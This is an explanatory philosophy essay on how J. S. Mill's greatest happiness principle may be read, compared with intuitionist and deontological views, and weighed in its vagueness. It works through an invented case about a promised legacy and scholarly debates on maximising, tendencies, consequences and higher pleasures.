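# Mill's Greatest Happiness Principle: How It Works, How It Differs from Deontology and What Its Vagueness Costs

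## Mill's principle and the job it was meant to do

The greatest happiness principle, or principle of utility, is the claim that an action is right to the extent that it tends to make people happier, and wrong to the extent that it tends to make them less happy. Its best-known statement comes from the British philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), in *Utilitarianism*, which he published as three articles in *Fraser's Magazine* in 1861 and as a short book in 1863. He wrote it for educated readers rather than specialists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, he mainly wanted to popularise a doctrine he had by then held for forty years.

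### What Mill inherited

Mill got the doctrine from his father's circle. James Mill and his friend Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) led the Philosophical Radicals, reformers who wanted to judge every law and institution by its effect on human happiness. Bentham had stated the test in 1776, calling it a "fundamental axiom" that the greatest happiness of the greatest number is the measure of right and wrong. He probably took the phrase from an English translation of the Italian penal reformer Cesare Beccaria (Burns, *Happiness and Utility*, 2005). For about forty years afterwards, he mostly called the doctrine the "principle of utility" in print. In 1823 he wrote that he now preferred "greatest happiness" because "utility" did not point clearly enough to pleasure and pain, but Mill kept both names.

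James Mill brought his son up to carry on this work. In the winter of 1821–22, aged fifteen, the younger Mill read Bentham on legislation in a French edition. He recalled in *Autobiography* (1873) that he had already been applying the greatest happiness standard all his life, but that Bentham's attack on rival ways of arguing was new to him and struck him forcefully. Bentham said that people who appealed to the "law of nature", "right reason" or "the moral sense" were presenting their own feelings as reasons. By the time Mill finished the last volume, the principle of utility had become the "keystone" of his beliefs and "gave unity to [his] conceptions of things".

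After a breakdown that lasted, on and off, from 1826 to 1830, Mill gave feeling and culture a much larger place in a happy life than his teachers had, and he rejected their view that each person ultimately seeks only his own pleasure. In *Remarks on Bentham's Philosophy* (1833), he also accused Bentham of confusing utility with "the principle of specific consequences". Bentham would ask only what harm follows if people commonly steal. Mill wanted to count the thief's character as well, since nobody can be a thief or a liar "without being much else". Both men accepted the same principle but disagreed about what to count when applying it.

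### The quarrel with the intuitionists

Mill's main opponents were the intuitionists, who held that the basic rules of morality are self-evident, so anyone who understands them can see that they are true without studying the consequences of following them. The most eminent in England was William Whewell (1794–1866), who became professor of moral philosophy at Cambridge in 1838. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, he believed that all knowledge depends partly on ideas that the mind itself supplies. In ethics he defended "independent" morality, which rests on conscience, duty or rectitude, against "dependent" morality, which aims at an external object such as pleasure or happiness.

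In a passage that Mill quotes in his 1852 review, "Whewell on Moral Philosophy", Whewell is willing to take it as true, "if the terms which it involves be duly understood", that actions are right in proportion as they promote the happiness of mankind. Nine years later Mill put almost the same words at the head of his own theory. But Whewell denied that this truth could be the basis of morality, for two reasons. He argued that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an action, and that explaining virtue by happiness is circular, because a good part of happiness, such as peace of mind and the approval of good people, comes from virtue.

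Mill answered the objection about calculation by arguing that if uncertainty about consequences ruled out a morality of consequences, it would also rule out ordinary prudence, yet people plan their lives by foresight every day. Moral rules need only estimates for whole classes of action, which are easier to make. This is a good answer to the charge that no estimate is possible, though it leaves open whether estimates can be precise enough to settle a close case. Mill answered the charge of circularity by saying that Whewell had attacked the wrong doctrine, since the test is everyone's happiness, not the agent's pleasure in his own virtue. He added that people who approve of an act are responding to its usefulness, so their approval presupposes no separate moral idea, though an intuitionist would dispute this.

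Mill complained that intuitionists have no way to settle conflicts between their rules. In the first chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he observes that they seldom list their self-evident principles and hardly ever reduce them to one. He argues that morality should rest on either a single principle or several with "a determinate order of precedence among them". Otherwise, when honesty conflicts with kindness, people will act on whichever feeling is stronger and consider it their duty.

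This also mattered politically, because if a widely shared moral feeling needs no further justification, a widely shared prejudice can pass as a moral law. Whewell had thought it absurd to give up any human happiness for a larger amount of animal happiness, because people are bound to one another by a tie they do not share with animals. Mill answered that slave owners felt just such a tie to other white men, and feudal nobles to other nobles. He called the dispute a contest of "progressive morality against stationary".

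Mill had been more sympathetic to the intuitionists in 1833, when he defended them against Bentham by arguing that the thoughtful ones appeal to what they take to be principles of human nature, not to private feelings. He also conceded that nobody can prove that we ought to regulate our conduct by utility, any more than anyone can prove the intuitionists' laws. He held to that concession in *Utilitarianism*, where he says that "questions of ultimate ends are not amenable to direct proof" and promises only considerations that might persuade a reasonable person. Since he doesn't claim to have proved his starting point, the advantage he claims over Whewell must be that his principle can settle conflicts between moral rules and show which rules need changing. It can do that only if people who apply it to the same facts mostly reach the same answer.

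### What the sentence claims

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill describes a creed that accepts utility as "the foundation of morals". Under it, actions are "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", and wrong to the extent that they tend to cause unhappiness. By happiness he means "pleasure, and the absence of pain", and by unhappiness "pain, and the privation of pleasure".

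The word "foundation" matters as much as the formula. "Keep your promises" is a moral rule, whereas the greatest happiness principle is, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "not a component of morality, but instead its basis". If Mill is right, keeping promises is a duty because it promotes happiness, the same standard settles conflicts between promises and other duties, and a rule that no longer promotes happiness should change. None of this follows from the formula alone. A person might believe that God has arranged the world so that right acts always promote happiness and still deny that this is what makes them right, which is roughly how Whewell differs from Mill.

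Mill bases his theory of right and wrong on a theory of what is good, which he calls a "theory of life". That theory is hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Mill used the word "utilitarianism" for both theories, but philosophers now separate them, since one could reject hedonism and still judge acts by the good they do.

Philosophers usually contrast Mill's principle with deontological theories, which hold that some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than the amount of good they produce. A deontologist may think it wrong to break a promise partly because it is a promise, even if breaking it would leave people happier overall. Whewell's independent morality was a theory of this kind.

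### A standard, not a method of choosing

Two common objections in Mill's day assumed that a utilitarian must have the general happiness in mind before every act. Critics said that nobody has time to calculate how each act would affect the general happiness, and that it asks too much of people to always act from a desire to promote it. Mill answered both by distinguishing what makes an act right from how a person should choose what to do. Philosophers now call the first a standard of right and the second a decision procedure, and Mill offered his principle as a standard of right.

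On motives, Mill says that a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment. He reckons that we do ninety-nine hundredths of what we do from motives other than duty, and that this is fine as long as duty does not forbid the act. On whether there is time to calculate, he points to sailors, who navigate with the *Nautical Almanack*, a book of tables that astronomers have worked out beforehand. Navigation still depends on astronomy, even though sailors use ready-made tables. In the same way, people rely on rules drawn from long experience, such as those against murder and theft, which Mill calls secondary principles.

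According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, a rule deserves this role on two conditions. Following it must usually, though not always, lead to the best results, and people must be unable to tell reliably in advance when it will not.

Scholars disagree about when a person may apply the principle directly instead of relying on rules. Mill writes that an appeal to first principles is "requisite" only when secondary principles conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds unusual cases in which following the rule would clearly do much worse than breaking it. Mill's wording favours the stricter view. But he also allows exceptions to the rule against lying, and in discussing them he says the principle would be worthless if it did not help with "weighing these conflicting utilities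 against one another".

A loose standard can do harm even if people seldom consult it. Most days nobody needs a theory to know that theft is wrong, but everyday moral rules are only as good as the standard behind them. Mill wants the standard for hard cases, where rules conflict or an accepted rule may be mistaken, and no ready-made rule settles those cases.

### Three ways of being vague

"Vague" here covers any looseness in the principle. Mill's sentence is loose in three different ways, and each needs a different repair.

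The word "happiness" has borderline cases. Mill describes a happy life as an existence of "few and transitory pains, many and various pleasures", not one of continuous rapture. A life with two bad weeks in it is clearly happy by this description and a life of constant agony is not, but no exact number of bad weeks separates happy lives from the rest. Anyone who needs a line can draw one, but its position will be somewhat arbitrary.

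Other words have more than one sense. "Tend" may refer to the likely effects of a particular act or to the usual effects of acts of its kind. Drawing a sharper line doesn't resolve this ambiguity. The reader has to choose a sense, and the same act may be right under one and wrong under the other.

Mill's sentence also leaves some questions unanswered. Suppose that an act does some good but a better act was available. Even precise definitions of "happiness" and "tend" would not settle whether the act was right, so someone has to add an answer. Mill fills some of these gaps himself. The sentence does not specify whose happiness counts, for example, but later in the chapter he explains that it is the happiness "of all concerned", and that the agent must be as impartial between himself and others as a benevolent spectator would be.

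A reading of the principle is a version that gives a specific answer to every such question. Two people can accept Mill's sentence but hold different readings of it and disagree about what to do.

In the same paragraph as the famous sentence, Mill admits that "much more requires to be said" to give a clear view of the standard, in particular about what the ideas of pain and pleasure include, "and to what extent this is left an open question". He has just used these ideas to explain happiness. "Pleasure" can mean a feeling or an activity that brings the feeling, as when someone calls surfing her greatest pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, finds that Mill uses the word both ways. Mill goes on to say that these further explanations do not affect the underlying theory that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends. This is too quick, because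 what the theory amounts to depends on what counts as pleasure.

Some of the openness was deliberate. Mill says in a footnote that he wants the word "utilitarian" to stand for the recognition of utility as a standard, "not any particular way of applying it". He also recognized, in his earlier review of Whewell, that a universal principle is not much more than "a thesaurus of commonplaces" without intermediate rules to connect it to particular questions.

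### Anna's promise

In an invented case, Anna has promised a dying friend that she will spend a legacy on a poetry reading room. The friend has since died, and nobody else knows about the promise. The money could pay for a funfair instead, but not for both.

The reading room would give 20 readers 30 units of pleasure each, or 600 in all. The funfair would give 500 visitors 2 units each, or 1,000 in all. These units are invented, and we assume that pleasure can be counted and that Anna's figures are right.

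## What "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness" means

Both of Anna's options would make people happier, so Mill's sentence, taken literally, implies that both are right. It also implies that the funfair is more right than the reading room, since it would bring 1,000 units of pleasure instead of 600. People do not usually talk this way. Someone in Anna's position wants to know which option she ought to choose, and whether choosing the other would be wrong.

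### Degrees of rightness

Crisp, in *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), points out that the wording also has the odd result that the same act can be right and wrong at once. If the funfair kept the neighbours awake, it would be right to the extent that it pleased its visitors and wrong to the extent that it annoyed the neighbours. Crisp makes sense of this with the example of someone who finds a purse containing thousands of pounds. Handing it in is right, and keeping a few hundred is wrong, but not as wrong as keeping it all. Crisp therefore takes the right act to be the morally best one and treats all the others as more or less wrong.

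For Mill, the best act is the one with the largest balance of pleasure over pain. In Crisp's example, an act that gives 20 units of pleasure and 6 of pain (a balance of 14) is better than one that gives 15 and 2 (a balance of 13), but worse than one that gives 15 and no pain. On this maximising reading, an act is right only if no available alternative would produce more happiness. So only the funfair is right, and the reading room is wrong even though it would please 20 people and hurt nobody.

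On David Brink's reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which combines maximising with degrees, the best available act is right and the others are more or less wrong depending on how close they come to it. This keeps something of "in proportion", but the proportion now depends on an act's distance from the best alternative rather than, as in Mill's wording, on the happiness it promotes. Suppose that Anna's neighbour also has a legacy, and that the best she can do with it is build a reading room worth 600 units. On Mill's literal wording, the neighbour's reading room is exactly as right as Anna's would be. On Brink's reading, the neighbour's is right and Anna's would be wrong, because Anna could have done 400 units better.

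Alastair Norcross, in a chapter of *The Blackwell Guide to Mill's Utilitarianism*, edited by West (2006), drops the line between right and wrong. On his "scalar" view, acts are only better or worse than one another, by larger or smaller amounts. In his example, morality requires the wealthy to give 10 per cent of their income to charity. Smith is hesitating between 9 and 10 per cent, and Jones between 11 and 12. In each case the larger gift would bring an extra $5,000 to people who need it. A utilitarian would try equally hard to persuade both men, because the money would do the same good. Yet the 10 per cent line makes Smith's choice one between wrong and right, and Jones's one between two acceptable gifts. Norcross concludes that a utilitarian has no reason to care about this line, or about one drawn at the best available act. On this view the funfair is better than the reading room by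 400 units, and there is no further fact about whether Anna must build it.

Norcross argues that a morality without requirements can still guide people, because reasons also come in degrees. If I judge that cauliflower is better for me than pizza, I have a reason to eat it, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the reason. This seems adequate for someone deciding what to do, but it fits Mill less well, since he often speaks of duties and wrongs. Norcross does not offer his theory as an interpretation of Mill.

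Norcross rejects reading "right" in Mill's sentence as simply "good". That reading would make the word "right" redundant, and he doubts that utilitarians have a satisfactory way to tell good acts from bad ones, as opposed to better from worse. Anna's case shows why separating good acts from bad ones is hard, since promoting happiness means raising it above some starting point. If Anna would otherwise leave the money in the bank, the reading room raises happiness by 600 units. If she would otherwise build the funfair, the reading room lowers it by 400. Mill does not specify the starting point, so even the literal verdict that both options are right depends on a comparison he leaves to the reader.

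### Does Mill ask for the most happiness?

As Crisp notes, Mill never uses the word "maximization". But he often uses "greatest", both in the name of the principle and in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where he says the standard is "the greatest amount of happiness altogether". *Mill's Moral Standard* (Eggleston, 2017) traces this language to 1824, when Mill called the greatest happiness of the greatest number "the only true end of morality".

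Scholars also cite the phrase "to the greatest extent possible" in support of the maximising reading. After describing the best kind of life as one as free as possible from pain and as rich as possible in enjoyments, Mill defines the standard of morality as the rules of conduct that, if observed, would secure such a life, to the greatest extent possible, for all mankind. Dryer (1969), in *Mill's Utilitarianism*, connects this phrase with Mill's later remark that the promotion of happiness is the test of "all human conduct". He concludes that, for Mill, the act a person should do is always the one that would produce more happiness than any alternative.

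For Dryer, an alternative is anything the agent would succeed in doing if she tried hard enough, which makes the test very demanding. If Anna could give the legacy to a hospital, where it would produce 3,000 units, she should not build the funfair either. On the literal wording, the hospital option does not change how right it is to build the funfair.

The trouble with Dryer's argument is that Mill's phrase describes what a set of rules should achieve. Mill does not ask the same of each act there, though it may be reasonable to do so, and his wording about particular acts is often weaker. He says that utilitarians consider a sacrifice wasted if it does not "increase, or tend to increase, the sum total of happiness". Any increase passes that test, even if a bigger one was available. Bentham had set a similar standard. According to Quinton's *Utilitarian Ethics*, he held that an act conforms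 to the principle of utility when it tends to increase happiness more than it tends to reduce it, a test that both of Anna's options pass.

Several scholars deny that Mill maximises at all. Eggleston lists Christopher Coope, John Skorupski and D. G. Brown among them, and quotes Brown's view that Mill was concerned with "common-sense dealing in utilities". He also cites David Levy and Sandra Peart, who imagine three people who could have either 2, 3 and 4 units of happiness or 1, 2 and 9. The second outcome has the larger total, 12 against 9, but Levy and Peart believe Mill would recommend the first because two of the three people would prefer it.

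The best evidence from Mill against the maximising reading is in his 1865 essay on the French philosopher Auguste Comte. Mill writes that everyone should be required to reach a certain standard of altruism, and that there is "a degree beyond which is not obligatory, but meritorious". If every act short of the best were wrong, nobody could do more than duty requires. A defender of the maximising reading can answer that Mill is describing what we may blame people for, which may differ from what is right. Still, the texts give much stronger support to the claim that Mill wanted as much happiness in the world as possible than to the claim that Anna does wrong whenever she produces less than she could.

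### Can a single act "tend" to do anything?

In 1953 the British philosopher J. O. Urmson argued that when Mill calls actions right in proportion as they "tend to promote happiness", he must be judging kinds of action rather than single acts, because strictly speaking only kinds of action have tendencies. Drinking alcohol may tend to cheer people up, Urmson said, but my drinking this particular glass either cheers me up or does not. On his reading, the right moral rules are those that require or forbid the right kinds of action. Urmson used this to support a reading of Mill as a rule utilitarian, someone who judges acts by whether they conform to the most useful rules.

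Fred Berger, Crisp and Brink have replied by pointing to Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), which Mill knew well, Bentham uses the principle of utility to judge "every action whatsoever", including "every action of a private individual", by its apparent tendency to increase or reduce happiness. He also says that an act's general tendency is more or less harmful according to "the sum total of its consequences". Crisp adds that in ordinary English a single thing can have a tendency, as when a particular ship has a tendency to starboard. If a drink cheers me up this evening and gives me a headache tonight, its overall tendency is the balance of the two effects. On this account, "tend to promote" means the same as "promote".

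The evidence from Bentham defeats Urmson's claim that only kinds of act can have tendencies, but it doesn't show that Mill always followed Bentham's usage. Later in the same chapter Mill says that mankind have been learning "the tendencies of actions" by experience, and Crisp agrees that there he means kinds of action. The phrase "increase, or tend to increase" is also awkward for Crisp, because Mill would hardly have needed both verbs if they meant the same thing. Mill may have had likely effects in mind, in the sense that launching a lifeboat tends to save lives even on a night when the crew arrives too late. *The Significance of Tendencies and Intentions* (2004) argues that "tendency" is a technical term in Mill and finds weaknesses in Berger's account of it.

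Mill's clearest remark on this comes in an 1872 letter to the logician John Venn. He agrees with Venn that we should test an action by "the natural consequences of the particular action", not by what would follow if everyone did the same. But he adds that asking what would happen if everyone did it is usually the only way to discover "the tendency of the act in the particular case". Eggleston explains the method with Venn's example of tax evasion. Because the harm done by one evader is hard to find, we look at the more obvious harm done by a great many and assign each of them a roughly equal share.

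In the letter, Mill certainly treats a single act as having a tendency, though he wrote it eleven years after *Utilitarianism*. Crisp takes it as support for reading Mill as an act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by its own effects. West is more cautious in *An Introduction to Mill's Utilitarian Ethics* (2004). He agrees that Mill rejects "what if everyone did that?" as a test of rightness, but points out that Mill could do so without judging every act separately, since he might still give established moral rules a role of their own.

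For Anna, whether we judge single acts or kinds of act could change the answer. If we judge the single act, we compare 1,000 units with 600. If we judge kinds of act, we first have to decide what kind of act building the funfair is. It would both provide entertainment for 500 people, which usually increases happiness, and break a promise to a dying friend, which usually does not.

West notes that this problem of description affects any test that asks what would happen if everyone did the same. West also notes David Lyons's argument that, on one way of choosing the description, the test leads to the same verdicts as judging acts one by one. For example, "secretly breaking a promise when this produces 400 more units of happiness than keeping it" also describes a kind of act, and every act of that kind does more good than keeping the promise would. So even if Urmson were right about "tend",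 he would still need a way to choose the kinds, and Mill's sentence does not provide one.

### Actual, expected and intended consequences

James Mill imagined a doctor who gives his patient a drug that unexpectedly proves fatal. The doctor acted wrongly if we judge him by the actual consequences, but rightly if we judge him by the consequences he intended or those a reasonable person would have expected. Intended and expected consequences can also differ. Suppose any competent doctor would have known the drug was dangerous, but this one sincerely believed it would cure the patient. He intended a good result but had no good reason to expect it.

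John Stuart Mill's most direct statement on intention and motive is in a footnote he added to *Utilitarianism* in 1864. Mill had said that saving a drowning man is right whatever the motive. A critic, the Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies, asked about a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in his act as well as his motive, because the rescue is only the first step of something far worse than leaving the man to drown. "The morality of the action depends entirely upon the intention," Mill wrote, meaning what the agent wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it, and it affects our opinion of the agent but not the morality of the act.

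Eggleston considers this statement unambiguous and thinks Mill says much the same in his 1838 essay on Bentham and his 1869 comments on the fatal drug. But the passages differ slightly on whose foresight counts. In the essay on Bentham, Mill says the morality of an action depends on its "foreseeable consequences". Crisp treats this as equivalent to the footnote, because Mill understood intention as the foresight of consequences. The careless doctor is a problem for this reading, because he did not foresee what he could and should have foreseen. *The Significance of Tendencies and Intentions* also reads Mill as a utilitarian about foreseeable consequences, and describes Mill's use of "intention" as unorthodox.

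Crisp nevertheless thinks that Mill's sentence is about actual consequences. He illustrates the difference between actual and expected consequences with a rash doctor who must choose between two treatments. One is certain to leave the patient with a welfare level of 25. The other has a 1 per cent chance of leaving him at 50 and will otherwise kill him. The doctor takes the gamble and it succeeds. She did the right thing if we judge by actual results, but something terrible if we judge by expected results, since the expected welfare from the risky treatment was only 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, against 25 from the safe one.

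To resolve this, Crisp adapts a distinction from the later utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. The rash doctor's act was objectively right, because it produced the most happiness, but subjectively wrong, because she had no good reason to expect that it would. The distinction also helps with the worry that we can never know all the consequences of an act, which may go on indefinitely. When people decide what to do, they can let the unknown benefits and the unknown harms cancel out, so someone who punches you on the nose cannot excuse it by saying that you might go on to campaign for safer streets.

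A utilitarian could sensibly hold this view, but it is less clear that Mill did. He does not draw the distinction in the footnote, and the word "entirely" leaves little room for a second kind of rightness that depends on how things turn out.

Now suppose the funfair would last one afternoon, with an even chance of rain. Rain would cut each visitor's pleasure from 2 units to 0.5, and the total from 1,000 to 250. The expected total is 625, halfway between the two totals. The reading room would give 600 whatever the weather.

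On the maximising reading with expected consequences, Anna should build the funfair, by a margin of 25 units. With actual consequences, the funfair is right if the day is dry, but if it rains she should have built the reading room. Intended consequences could give another result. If Anna never looks at the forecast and sincerely expects sunshine, she foresees 1,000 units, and the footnote seems to make the funfair right even when the chance of rain is 90 per cent and the expected total is only 325.

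The expected totals are equal when the chance of rain is about 53 per cent. If only the best act is right, a small error in the forecast could therefore lead Anna to choose the wrong act. If "in proportion" means that rightness comes in degrees, the same error hardly matters, because 625 and 600 are almost equally good.

### How much weight the sentence can bear

All of these arguments treat Mill's sentence as if he had chosen each word with care. Eggleston warns against relying too heavily on its wording, because it comes early in the chapter and may be only a simple summary of the general idea of utilitarianism. The formula's history supports him. Mill had already quoted Whewell accepting something very close to it, and wording that both men could accept was probably not meant to settle disputes among utilitarians. Many of those disputes also took shape much later. According to West, the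 terms "act-utilitarianism" and "rule-utilitarianism" date only from 1959.

On the other hand, Mill invites close reading. At the end of his first chapter he says that the chief obstacle to the principle's acceptance is the "very imperfect notion ordinarily formed of its meaning", and he offers the second chapter as the remedy. The sentence that opens his explanation therefore probably tells us something about what he meant.

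It seems reasonable to trust the sentence on the point it was plainly written to make, that acts are right or wrong because of their effects on happiness. On narrower questions, Mill's more specific remarks are better evidence. He wrote the 1864 footnote to answer a critic who had asked what part the agent's state of mind plays in the rightness of an act, so the footnote should count for more on that question than the word "tend". No comparable remark settles whether Anna must choose the best option available or only a good one.

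## How Mill measures pleasure and pain

Anna's figures, 30 units of pleasure for each reader and 2 for each visitor to the funfair, were assumed. Anyone applying Mill's principle to a real legacy has to find such figures or decide without them. Bentham thought a careful person could estimate them, at least roughly, and he listed what to look for.

### Bentham's sum

In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham names seven "dimensions" of pleasure and pain. The first two are intensity and duration. Certainty is how likely the feeling is to occur, and propinquity is how soon it will come. Fecundity is the chance that a pleasure will lead to more pleasures, and purity is the chance that it will not lead to pains. Extent is the number of people affected.

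Riley (2019), in *Bentham, Mill, Stoicism and Higher Pleasures*, shows how these could yield a single figure. For one person and one pleasure, he multiplies four of them:

value = intensity × duration × certainty × propinquity

Intensity is the amount of pleasure per unit of time. Certainty is a probability between 0 and 1, and propinquity is a discount, also between 0 and 1, on distant pleasures.

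Suppose one of Anna's readers would get 3 units of pleasure an hour for 10 hours, or 30 units in total. If the reading room has a 90 per cent chance of opening, the figure falls to 27. If Anna also multiplies this by 0.8 because the room will take a year to build, it falls to 21.6. She would then add any later pleasures, such as those of a reader who takes up writing, and subtract any later pains. After doing this for every reader, she would add up the results, do the same for the funfair and compare the totals.

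The formula is Riley's, since Bentham did not write one down. Frederick Rosen doubts that Bentham thought different kinds of pleasure could be added together. Riley replies that Bentham's instructions for estimating the tendency of an act make sense only if different pleasures can be added. Riley seems right here, because Bentham tells his reader to sum the pleasures on one side and the pains on the other. But Bentham didn't expect anyone to do this before every decision.

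Some of the seven dimensions also have nothing to do with how good a pleasure is in itself. An hour's reading next year, for example, will be just as pleasant when it comes as an hour's reading today. Only intensity and duration belong to the pleasure itself. We can measure duration with a clock, but Bentham gives no unit for intensity. He also has to assume that pleasure is the same sort of feeling wherever it comes from, so that the pleasures of poetry and of a merry-go-round can be added together.

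### Mill's test

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill compares two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both which one they prefer. He does not add quality as an eighth dimension to Bentham's calculation, and he offers no calculation of his own.

In Mill's test, a group of competent judges compares two pleasures. A competent judge must have experienced both and be able to appreciate and enjoy both. Mill adds that the best judges have habits of "self-consciousness and self-observation", presumably because people can misremember what they enjoyed. The judges must set aside any feeling of moral duty to prefer one pleasure and ignore the consequences of each. For example, if someone prefers poetry because it impresses her employer, her preference doesn't show how good poetry is as a pleasure. Each judge then says which pleasure she would rather have, and if all or almost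 all of them agree, the one they choose is the more desirable pleasure.

Mill is best known for using this test to show that some pleasures are better in quality than others, but he thinks we have nothing else to go on for quantity either. "What means are there of determining which is the acutest of two pains," he asks, except the verdict of people who have felt both? He applies the same test to weighing pleasure against pain. He says that pain is always a different kind of thing from pleasure, so we cannot subtract one from the other. Only experienced people can judge whether a particular pleasure is worth a particular pain. A mountaineer, for example, can say whether the view was worth the blisters without measuring either in units.

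The test therefore produces only a ranking. If the judges prefer an afternoon in the reading room to one at the funfair, we know that reading is better, but not whether it is slightly better or ten times better. A ranking is enough for someone deciding how to spend her own afternoon. But Anna has to compare 20 afternoons in the reading room with 500 at the funfair, so she needs to know how much better reading is. She also faces the further problem of comparing the pleasures of different people.

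She could learn more from the judges by asking about amounts. If a judge would give up 4 hours at the funfair for 1 hour in the reading room, but not 5, then an hour of reading is worth between 4 and 5 hours of funfair to her. Mill seems to allow for this when he says that the preference of the judges is also the rule for measuring quality "against quantity", but he never makes such a measurement. The ratio might also change with the amounts, since the fifth hour at the funfair is rarely as good as the first.

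#### When the judges disagree

If the judges differ, Mill says that we must accept the majority's verdict as final, but he does not explain why. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility*, compares the judges to a jury. They are trying to discover which pleasure is in fact better, and they could all be wrong, but there is no higher court. On this view, we should believe the majority because it is more likely to be right than any one judge. If three judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and the figure rises with more judges.

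However, independence is a demanding requirement. If Mill's judges all learned to admire poetry at the same sort of school, a thousand of them may be hardly more reliable than one.

Majorities can also fail to produce a ranking, even when every judge is clear about her own preferences. Suppose one judge ranks poetry above music above chess, a second ranks music above chess above poetry, and a third ranks chess above poetry above music. Two of the three prefer poetry to music, two prefer music to chess, and two prefer chess to poetry, so these majorities give no ranking. Mill doesn't discuss this problem, which the French mathematician Condorcet had described in the previous century. It need not arise often, and it cannot arise where almost all the judges give the same ranking.

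### What "any quantity" means

Mill distinguished pleasures by quality to answer critics who called hedonism a doctrine fit only for pigs. Earlier utilitarians had replied that mental pleasures last longer, cost less and are safer than bodily ones. Mill agrees, but thinks this reply makes the superiority of mental pleasures depend on their circumstances. He holds that some pleasures are better as pleasures, even when duration, cost and safety are equal. These higher pleasures use the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings.

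Mill says that if competent judges place one pleasure so far above another that they would not give it up "for any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of", then its superiority in quality makes quantity "of small account". Scholars have drawn two quite different theories from this claim.

In one theory, quality works as a weight, so enough quality can make up for a lack of quantity, and the reverse. Saunders compares pleasure to wine. Someone who cares only about wine may prefer a glass of something excellent to a bottle of something poor, yet still prefer a full bottle to a thimbleful of wine that is only slightly better. In the other theory, quality has absolute priority, so the smallest amount of a higher pleasure is worth more than any amount of a lower one.

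Anna's case shows the difference between treating quality as a weight and giving higher pleasures absolute priority. The funfair offers 1,000 units of pleasure and the reading room 600. If quality is a weight, the reading room wins once a unit of poetry counts for more than about 1.67 units of funfair (1,000 ÷ 600). At a weight of 2, it scores 1,200 and wins. But if the funfair attracted 5,000 visitors instead of 500, a weight of 2 would no longer be enough. With absolute priority, the reading room wins even with one reader, however many visitors the funfair has.

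Each theory has an awkward consequence. Crisp imagines a soul who must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived for 77 years, and the life of an oyster that has only the faintest pleasure but can live for any length of time. If Haydn enjoys 1,000 units of pleasure a year, or 77,000 in all, and the oyster enjoys 1 unit a year, the oyster catches up after 77,000 years. If we count Haydn's pleasures ten times over, it catches up after 770,000. So giving Haydn's pleasures more weight only postpones when the oyster has the better life, whereas giving them absolute priority means it never does. Saunders thinks worries about unlimited amounts are irrelevant, because Mill mentions only the amounts "which their nature is capable of", and people do not live for 770,000 years.

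Giving higher pleasures absolute priority also causes problems in more ordinary choices. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, adapts an example from Elizabeth Anderson that compares three lives. The first has many books but no desserts, the second has many desserts but no books, and the third has many desserts and slightly fewer books than the first. Most people would choose the third. But if books are the higher pleasure and have absolute priority, the third life must be worse than the first, because no amount of dessert can make up for having fewer books.

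#### Riley against Schmidt-Petri

Jonathan Riley and Christoph Schmidt-Petri have argued about this passage since 2003. Mill writes that if judges choose one pleasure over a larger quantity of another, we may conclude that the chosen pleasure has higher quality. In *Mill on Quality and Quantity*, Schmidt-Petri (2003) says that most readers reverse this inference and take Mill to mean that judges will choose a higher-quality pleasure whatever the quantities. By analogy, if a runner wins a race by a mile, we may conclude that she is the faster runner, but faster runners do not always win by a mile.

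Riley argues that higher pleasures have absolute priority over lower ones. In *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part II* (2009), he writes that a pleasure is of higher quality only if "even a bit" of it is more pleasant than any finite quantity of the other. He thinks the highest pleasures include the feeling of security that people get from a system of equal rights. If he is right, no amount of selfish pleasure can justify giving up that security. Schmidt-Petri, in *On an Interpretation of Mill’s Qualitative Utilitarianism*, objected that the passages Riley quotes do not support him when read in context. Riley answered in *What are Millian Qualitative Superiorities?* (2008) that Schmidt-Petri had misrepresented his view and ignored obvious evidence for it. Saunders, in *Reinterpreting the Form of Qualitative Hedonism Advanced by J.S. Mill* (2011), disagrees with both.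 He denies that quality is a kind of quantity, finite or infinite, and sees no reason to think that judges always prefer the higher pleasure.

Beaumont has a good reply to Schmidt-Petri's point about the direction of the "if". Mill introduces the passage by saying that there is "but one possible answer" to the question of what he means by a difference of quality. If only one thing can make a pleasure higher in quality, then every pleasure that is higher in quality must have it. The question is then what that one thing is, because Mill gives his answer in two sentences. The first mentions only a "decided preference" for one of two pleasures, and the second adds the refusal to trade it for any quantity of the other. Beaumont thinks the second sentence corrects the first. He notes that Mill had once teased Bentham for being unwilling to do what ordinary writers do, which is to say slightly more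 than the truth in one sentence and correct it in the next.

He also cites Mill's 1854 diary, where Mill wrote that "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower". This is the best evidence for Riley because it is unconditional. But Mill did not specify how much less, and he never published the diary.

Even if Beaumont is right about the two sentences, the passage does not establish as much as Riley needs. "Any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of" can be no more than a lifetime's worth. The passage therefore shows that a judge would not swap her poetry for a lifetime of funfairs, but not how much the pleasures of 500 different visitors would be worth together. Sturgeon, in *Mill's Hedonism*, adds that the trades Mill describes are very large. An educated person refuses to become an ignoramus, and a human being refuses to become an animal. The chapter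 has no example of someone refusing a small trade, such as missing one page of Homer for a good dinner.

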